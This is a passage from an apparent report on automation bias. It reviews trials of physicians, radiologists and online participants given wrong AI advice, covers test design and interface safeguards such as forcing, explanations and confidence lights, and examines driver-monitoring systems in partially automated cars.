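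A designer needs a test group without advice more than either of these. Both groups in the trial had advice, so it compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If unaided physicians would also have scored 62% on the altered vignettes, the wrong advice merely failed to help. If they would have scored 80%, it led some physicians to miss diagnoses they would have made on their own. KAUST's talk notice *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) wrongly describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians, whom the trial did not include.

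The same group's earlier trial did include physicians working without AI. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches, physicians using GPT-4o scored 71% in that trial and physicians with only conventional resources scored 43%. If the two sets of vignettes were equally hard, physicians in the later trial did better with half of the advice wrong than they would have done without AI. But the vignettes may not have been equally hard, which is why the same trial should include a group without AI.

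Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about what the trial leaves open, but the physicians accepted wrong outputs often enough to lower their scores, which is overreliance whatever the cause. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since tested a way to reduce it (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026).

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Two tests of other tools suggest that wrong advice makes users' decisions worse. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after they saw made-up AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans by 29. Because the doctors had already given their own answers, many of them must have abandoned a correct one. The doctors also became slightly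 more confident.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the final analysis of 60 cases, 28 of which the tool got wrong. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

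Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These small changes seem unlikely to explain a 32-point drop. More likely, the readers looked at much the same places but judged those places differently when the tool had left them unmarked.

With AI, the readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it. People may find it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice a missing one. However, every reader did the unaided round first, and a general reluctance to call women back in the second round would also lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy cases cleared. When testers ask people to read the same cases twice, half the people should start with the tool.

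### Whether experience protects people

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
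| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a test with only correct advice would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still in fewer than half of the cases. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

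The two columns come from different mammograms, and every mammogram came with a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that would explain some of the gap between the columns. This problem affects the comparison between groups less, because all the groups saw the same mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the percentages do not apply directly to a tool in use.

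A smaller study found an even clearer effect of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who searched the same brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

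Experience seems to help people reject a tool's errors, at least in reading images. But the highly experienced mammogram readers in Taib's study still missed many more cancers when the tool missed them. A test on senior specialists may overestimate how often the junior staff who will use the tool at night will catch its errors. Testers should recruit both groups and report their results separately.

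### When the results contradict the tool

In all of these tests, people had to spot the error from the case itself. Physicians may also learn that a tool is wrong from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026, *Doctors vs. Algorithms*) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each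 group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Because the physicians followed the labels, they collected little evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. Judging how well a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Clinics have the same problem whenever a tool's advice determines who gets a test or a treatment.

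In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, but those who rated it higher did not follow its labels more closely. A survey about trust would therefore have been a poor guide to their behavior.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. They were also volunteers from an online platform who described themselves as doctors. These reasons do not justify their ratings of the useless drug, which they scored at 47 or more although untreated patients recovered just as often.

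It is less clear that the AI caused the mistake. Earlier work had already found that people credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for part of the error, the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. In 2025, the same researchers had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users with a classification they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's suspicion that people might follow a wrong lead from any source that looks authoritative.

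### From half the advice wrong to one output in a hundred

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, each physician in the treatment group could read six recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. With so many errors, testers get useful data from a small number of busy people. They can learn whether users can find a certain kind of error, which kinds are hardest to find, and whether one version of an interface works better than another under the same conditions.

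Testing users with deliberately wrong advice overstates how many errors they will catch in a clinic where the tool is wrong once in a hundred cases. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in visual search experiments that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and errors are rarer in the clinic than in the test. Users who have just noticed two absurd recommendations will also read the next one with more suspicion.

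Other differences can make the catch rate lower in a test than at work. No patient suffers if a test participant is careless, so some participants may check less than they would at work. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written vignettes or structured tasks. With a vignette, participants cannot ask the patient follow-up questions or see the patient again a week later with new symptoms, either of which might expose a wrong diagnosis. The catch rate in a clinic could therefore be higher than the rate measured with vignettes, though for a reliable tool the vignette rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

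The average score from such a test also needs reweighting to a clinic's error rate before anyone applies it there. Qazi's physicians scored an estimated 84.9% with unaltered advice and 61.7% with wrong advice. If the advice were wrong in 5% of cases, their average would be 0.95 × 84.9 + 0.05 × 61.7 = 83.7%, only about one point lower than with no seeded errors. If physicians became less watchful because errors were rare, and scored 40% on the wrong-advice cases, the average would still be 82.7%. Because a large fall in the catch rate can barely change the average, testers should report the wrong-advice cases separately.

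Testers can estimate how the rarity of errors affects detection by giving groups different error rates, such as one in two, one in ten and one in thirty, and measuring how quickly the share of errors users catch falls. They can also give each participant a long run of correct outputs followed by a single error. This is closer to real use, but it yields only one wrong-advice case per person.

### How many cases a test needs

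Suppose that a team wants to know whether a new interface raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of wrong-advice cases in each arm is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*k*₁(1 − *k*₁) + *k*₂(1 − *k*₂))]² ÷ (*k*₁ − *k*₂)²,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. With 0.4 and 0.6, the result is about 97 cases per arm. If each physician sees three wrong recommendations, that means 33 physicians per arm. Smaller improvements need far larger tests: telling 50% from 60% takes about 388 cases per arm.

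These numbers assume that every case is independent, but three answers from one careful physician resemble each other more than answers from three different physicians. To correct for this clustering, the team multiplies *n* by

1 + (*c* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *c* is the number of wrong-advice cases per physician and *ρ* measures how similar one physician's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the team needs 46 physicians per arm instead of 33. Giving each physician 12 wrong recommendations instead of three would reduce this only to 26, at four times the work for each of them.

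The errors used in a test are a sample, just as the physicians are. If every physician sees the same three wrong recommendations and one happens to be glaring, recruiting more physicians will not correct the result. A team that wants to generalise to the tool's other errors should use a few dozen and give each physician a different selection.

At a realistic error rate of 3%, getting 97 errors per arm requires more than 3,200 outputs, or about 100 for each of 33 physicians. Few clinicians will volunteer to review that many, which is one reason to seed errors into live work instead.

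## Choosing when and how advice is shown

The catch rate in a test depends on the interface as well as on the tool. The same advice can reach users before or after they have formed an opinion, with or without reasons or a confidence score, and a designer can withhold some of it altogether. Many of these choices make people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. Let *g* be the number of percentage points that a measure adds to users' accuracy when the tool is wrong, and *b* the number it takes away when the tool is right. With an error rate of *p*, the measure improves overall accuracy when

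*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, a measure that lowers users' accuracy by one percentage point when the advice is right has to raise it by more than 32 points when the advice is wrong to improve accuracy overall. If the designer thinks that accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, a gain of just over three points is enough to justify the measure.

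### Before or after the user has an opinion

A trial published in 2026 found little support for having people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Many designers treat this order as the safe default because people can then compare the advice with their own answer and look more closely where the two disagree. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group pasted each case into the chatbot and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answer, read the chatbot's analysis, and revised or kept their answer.

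Physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's advice and 82% after revising their answers. Those who saw the advice first averaged 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of physicians could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient.

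Judging first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Over 1,000 cases, a difference of 57 to 92 seconds would add about 16 to 26 hours of physicians' time.

One likely reason for the result is that the AI was better at these cases than the physicians. People who closely follow a better adviser will do well on average, and seeing the advice first probably makes them follow it more closely. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it does not show which order lets more errors through. In the judge-first arm, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician read the advice and fell in 12.

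The second reason is a flaw that a designer can fix. Physicians in the judge-first arm pasted in their own answers, so the AI's opinion was not independent. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this arm and 3% of the time in the other, even though the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's input. To avoid repeating the physician's errors, the system should generate its answer from the case alone, store it, and show it once the physician has committed to an answer.

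Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can fail even when that advice is independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI showed them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so some had apparently become surer without looking again.

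People who see advice first do not always copy it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because copying would barely change the notes if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions that physicians would have reached anyway.

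Asking users to judge before they see the advice makes most sense where they are about as good as the tool and a wrong answer does lasting harm. Where the tool is clearly better and mistakes are easy to undo, the trial by Everett and colleagues supports showing the advice at once. If a team asks for a first judgement, it should look at what users write. Blank or one-word answers mean they are waiting for the tool, and a user who switches every time the tool disagrees gains nothing from the extra step.

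### Making people stop before they accept

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with two others in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap, but on a quarter of the questions it recommended replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

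Buçinca and colleagues compared designs that showed AI advice immediately with three forcing designs, taken as a group. In the immediate designs, participants saw the recommendation with an explanation and, in some cases, a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click a button to see the recommendation, or wait 30 seconds for it. A further analysis found no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

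| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Judging by the averages in the table, accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. With a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of 5 when it was right, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the tool was wrong in more than about one case in five. This is a rough estimate, since the loss could be partly chance. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems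 During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes the experiment as showing that forcing made people follow correct advice less.

Few teams would release a tool that is wrong one time in five, so forcing users to think on every case is usually a poor choice unless wrong advice does much more harm than missed right advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing users to think only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose a tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and 25 of them fall among 100 cases the designer can identify in advance. At the rates above, forcing on all 1,000 cases would prevent about 6 mistakes and cause about 49, while forcing on only those 100 would prevent about 5 and cause about 4. With a 30-second wait per case, users would spend 50 minutes waiting instead of more than eight hours.

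Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead a team to drop the version that helps users catch the most errors. People who have a choice may also stop using a tool they dislike or find a way around the forcing step.

Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which named both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people high on this measure. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient, so forcing may help most people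 notice an error but help fewer of them find the right answer. The people who enjoyed effortful thinking were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

A forcing step has stopped working and only adds a delay when users get through it without thinking, for example by clicking the button as soon as the case opens or reading their email during the wait.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

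An explanation should let users see when the tool's reasoning is bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers. The workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentence that best supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it was a short argument.

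On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better.

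Participants' comments about their methods help to explain this. In a sample of those comments, 29 people reported using the highlights to skim the review faster, and 17 reported using them to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who is skimming may stop at a highlighted sentence that supports the wrong answer, before reaching the sentence that contradicts it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. As the maze got harder, explanations reduced overreliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation took less effort to understand. Paying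 more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

These findings fit with those of Bansal and colleagues. A check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *c* is the time and effort the check takes. Deciding whether a short argument about a logic question is sound takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the argument barely lowers *c*. But it makes the answer sound more plausible, which lowers the user's estimate of *p* and makes a check seem less worthwhile. In a hard maze, by contrast, checking whether a proposed route runs into a wall is much quicker than finding a route.

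The book reviews may have been an exception for a similar reason. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people found those reviews easy, so they could probably see quickly that the highlighted sentence did not support the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues instead suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

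*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to confirm, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias.

Designers can test an explanation by giving one group of users the case and the tool's answer, giving another group the explanation as well, and timing how long each group takes to decide correctly whether the answer is right. If the explanation saves no time, it is probably only persuading people. "The patient's potassium is 6.1, in the blood test from Tuesday" passes this test more easily than a paragraph on why the diagnosis is likely, because a physician can check the blood test. In a seeded-error test, an explanation that only persuades makes users accept both right and wrong advice more often.

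### Confidence displays

A confidence display attaches a score or colour to each output to show users which ones to check. In the review tasks run by Bansal and colleagues, such a display would have been quite a good guide. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI got one wrong among the 25 it was most confident about and seven wrong among the rest.

Suppose a user has time to check half of these 50 reviews and spots 80% of the errors in the ones they check. If they chose reviews at random, they would catch 40% of all the errors on average. Checking the 25 low-confidence reviews instead would raise that to 70%.

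However, the user would then have no chance of catching the high-confidence error, which random checking would have caught 40% of the time. A confidence display draws attention away from confident errors, making them harder to catch than with no display. Some participants described relying on confidence in this way. One wrote of the AI, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." If a tool is often confident when it is wrong, as the AI teammates in the quiz tournament were, the display can do more harm than good.

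Bansal and colleagues tried to make better use of the AI's confidence with "adaptive explanations". When the AI was confident, the interface explained only its answer. When it was less confident, the interface also showed the best evidence for the alternative. As intended, people agreed with the AI less on the uncertain cases. But a user who doubts the AI's answer may still not know the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

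Qazi and colleagues tested a confidence display against deliberately wrong advice in their 2026 trial. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult if they wished. Three of the six recommendations contained clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge:

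- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, at the top of the panel.
- A percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models from different companies.

In Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with standard warnings about AI.

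Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). For comparison, wrong advice on half of the cases lowered scores by about 12 points in the group's 2025 trial. The true effect could be large or very small, but this is some of the most direct evidence that changing the interface can protect physicians from a language model's errors.

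The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases and no separate result for correct advice. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, they must have raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, that gain would add only 0.8 points to the average, and a loss of 0.8 points on correct advice would cancel it. A hospital would need the separate results before adopting the display, because an orange light could make a physician abandon a correct recommendation.

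The trial may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in use. Researchers had planted the errors, and a language model may recognise a planted error more easily than one it would make itself. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three models that rated the recommendations. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake in a clinic, the same model may rate that mistake highly, and the other two may share it. A wrong diagnosis could then get an orange or even a green light. Physicians in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

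A team that uses such a display should have someone check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. Users will rarely check these themselves, so without a sample nobody will find out how often the outputs marked green are wrong.

### Withholding advice where the tool is weak

A designer who knows that a tool does badly on a recognisable kind of case can make it withhold advice on those cases. This prevents the harm of wrong advice but also loses the benefit of right advice, so the rule from the start of this section applies again. In the meal experiment, wrong advice shown immediately lowered accuracy by 41 points compared with no AI, and right advice raised it by about 32. On those figures, withholding advice improves accuracy only where the tool is wrong more than about 44% of the time, so advice can still help overall on cases where the tool does much worse than usual.

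Even that threshold may be too low when users know the subject well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, following the AI was associated with better outcomes than following the treating clinicians' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as when several organ systems showed abnormal values. These seem to be the cases in which to withhold the AI's advice.

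Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician received the advice in one of three forms.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
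| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time, so the 44% threshold would have ruled it out. Yet physicians who saw it made the best decisions of any group. Their lead over physicians with no advice could be due to chance (*P* = 0.077), but their lead over those who saw options to avoid was statistically significant. At the least, the recommendations did not do the harm that their low accuracy would suggest.

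The physicians did copy some bad recommendations. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% for physicians who had not seen the recommendation. The increase was similar for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

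The less directive formats, meant to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning, did not help. Some physicians were frustrated by conflicting options shown with similar confidence. Physicians who were shown options to avoid were less likely to choose a good treatment when the AI wrongly warned against it.

Designers should therefore decide whether to withhold advice by comparing how well users do with and without it on the cases in question. The tool's accuracy on those cases is relevant but not enough to decide, because wrong advice can still help. In the meal experiment a wrong answer was of little use, but a wrong dose can be close to the right one, and a specialist may know which way to adjust it.

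Withholding advice has its own risk because people may take silence as an all-clear. Taib and colleagues found that mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. An interface should distinguish "no abnormality found" from "this scan was not assessed". If users do worse on cases where advice is withheld than similar users who see the advice, the tool is withholding too much.

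### Disclaimers and repeated warnings

The easiest measure is a permanent notice that the tool can make mistakes. It appears beside every output, so it doesn't help people tell which ones are wrong. People also soon stop reading it because it never changes or requires a response. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's study.

A more specific message may do better, at least briefly. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 149 participants. Some of them saw a chart of an AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust before they wrote two short texts with its help. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the finished text by an average of 20%. This shows that participants used the AI less, but not that they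 caught more of its mistakes. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so participants seem to have become warier of the tool in general. Each participant was also tested in a single session, which was too short for them to get used to the message.

Pop-up warnings can be specific to a case, but they become less informative as the tool improves. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of a tool's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If the tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, users see 24 justified warnings and 97 false alarms, so about one warning in five is justified. If a later version makes only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, users see 4 justified warnings and about 100 false alarms, so about one in 26 is justified.

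People who dismiss a warning then nearly always turn out to be right, so they pay less attention to the next one. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue. It can set in even where every warning is worth checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through wastes ten hours. If 4% of warnings are justified, checking after a warning saves an average of 19 minutes, which is more than the five minutes it takes, but the user finds nothing in nearly every check.

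A designer can slow the habit of dismissing warnings unread by interrupting people only when an error is likely or the harm would be severe, and by stating the reason in the warning. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" gives a physician something to look up, unlike "Please review carefully." Raising the threshold for a warning lets more errors pass without one, so the team has to weigh the harm from those errors against the harm from more frequent interruptions. The team can tell from the logs that a warning has stopped working if users close it faster than anyone could read it, and do so equally often when it is justified.

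| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or risk | Sign that it is not working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording a judgement before seeing advice | The user adopts the tool's answer without forming one | Extra time, and less benefit from a tool that is better than the user | First answers are empty, or users switch whenever the tool disagrees |
| A delay or a button before the advice | The user accepts advice by reflex | Waiting time, dislike, and less use of right advice | Users click at once or do something else while they wait |
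| An explanation that is quick to check | Checking takes as long as doing the task | More trust in wrong answers if the explanation only persuades | Acceptance of right and wrong advice rises together |
| A confidence score or colour for each output | The user does not know which outputs to check | Less checking of confident errors | A random sample finds errors among high-confidence outputs |
| Withholding advice on some cases | The tool misleads users where it is weak | Lost right advice, and silence taken as an all-clear | Users do worse on withheld cases than similar users with advice |
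| A rare warning with a specific reason | The user overlooks a likely or dangerous error | Interruptions and false alarms | Users close warnings faster than they could read them |
| A permanent disclaimer | A new user does not know that the tool can err | False reassurance for the organisation | Catch rates are the same with and without it |

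## Keeping drivers attentive while the car steers

Most of these measures do little to help someone supervise a car that steers itself. A physician can check a blood test before acting on a tool's advice. But a car with partial automation (Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE) steers and controls its speed continuously, and its actions take effect unless the driver intervenes. The driver gets no recommendation to accept or reject, and often no sign that the car has made a mistake.

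The mistakes are also far apart. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At 50 miles an hour, that is 10 to 20 hours of driving, while people in Parasuraman's flight simulation grew complacent in about 20 minutes.

When the automation makes a mistake, the driver may have only seconds to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which all 32 drivers drifted into the oncoming lane when the automation reached its limit in a bend. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to move their hands to the wheel. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 32 to 47 metres in that time.

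Drivers also look in different places when they give up the steering. In ordinary driving the eyes guide the hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down once the car steers. According to research cited in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers with their hands off the wheel spread their gaze more widely and glance less often at the places that matter most for safety.

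### Hands, head and eyes

On 7 May 2016, Autopilot was steering Joshua Brown's Tesla at 74 miles an hour on a Florida highway when a truck turned left across its path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Brown and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and Quartz reported that Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

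The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Autopilot measured attention by steering torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. The NTSB called touching the wheel a "poor surrogate" for engagement (Fortune, 2017). Driving is mainly visual, and someone can hold the wheel while reading a text message. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to "develop applications to more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" (quoted in Consumer Reports). In 2020, after investigating Walter Huang's death, it asked federal agencies to set a performance standard for driver monitoring systems and make the systems compulsory. The NTSB's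 *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the lack of such a standard as a safety problem. It also describes complacency among paid safety drivers, which the NTSB found when it investigated test cars such as the Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

Torque sensors can trigger warnings for drivers who are holding the wheel, while a distracted driver can avoid a warning by nudging it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, when Autopilot relied on torque alone. According to the IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the car issued 3,858 attention warnings in a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had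 at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze measures something closer to attention. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the system may have to rely on head position, but a driver can look down at a phone or doze with their head upright. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla owners have fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Designers should therefore make the system respond to a covered lens or a hidden face as it would to a driver looking away.

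Few carmakers did this when IIHS first rated their safeguards. IIHS engineers tested the systems by blocking the camera, obscuring the driver's face, looking down, taking their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, holding a foam block the size of a phone. The IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of the 14 systems responded properly to all of these tests. Ford's systems came closest, issuing an alert immediately when the lens or the driver's face was covered, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were full.

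Hands are still worth monitoring, because a driver whose hands are full needs longer to take over. IIHS asks that systems monitor both gaze and hands.

### When to alert

Looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to the IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). But an alert after every two-second glance would go off so often that drivers would learn to ignore it. IIHS asks for a warning in two forms, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging.

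At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 310 metres in those 10 seconds, so an attention alert can't protect against a hazard that appears three seconds ahead. It is meant to break the driver's habit of looking away, before any hazard appears.

A limit on the length of each glance can miss a driver who looks away often. A driver who repeatedly looks away for nine seconds and then watches the road for five never triggers a ten-second alert, yet has their eyes off the road 64% of the time. To catch this pattern, a system can also count repeated glances or add up the time spent looking away over the last half-minute or so.

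Drivers learn to work around alerts. Between the first and fourth weeks of the Tesla study, the rate of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they had to respond. Around the time of an alert, they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before, and they took their hands off again sooner after it ended.

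A carmaker that tracked only how often warnings escalated would have judged this a success. It has to measure where drivers look after weeks of use, because a one-day trial would end before drivers had learned the timing of the warnings.

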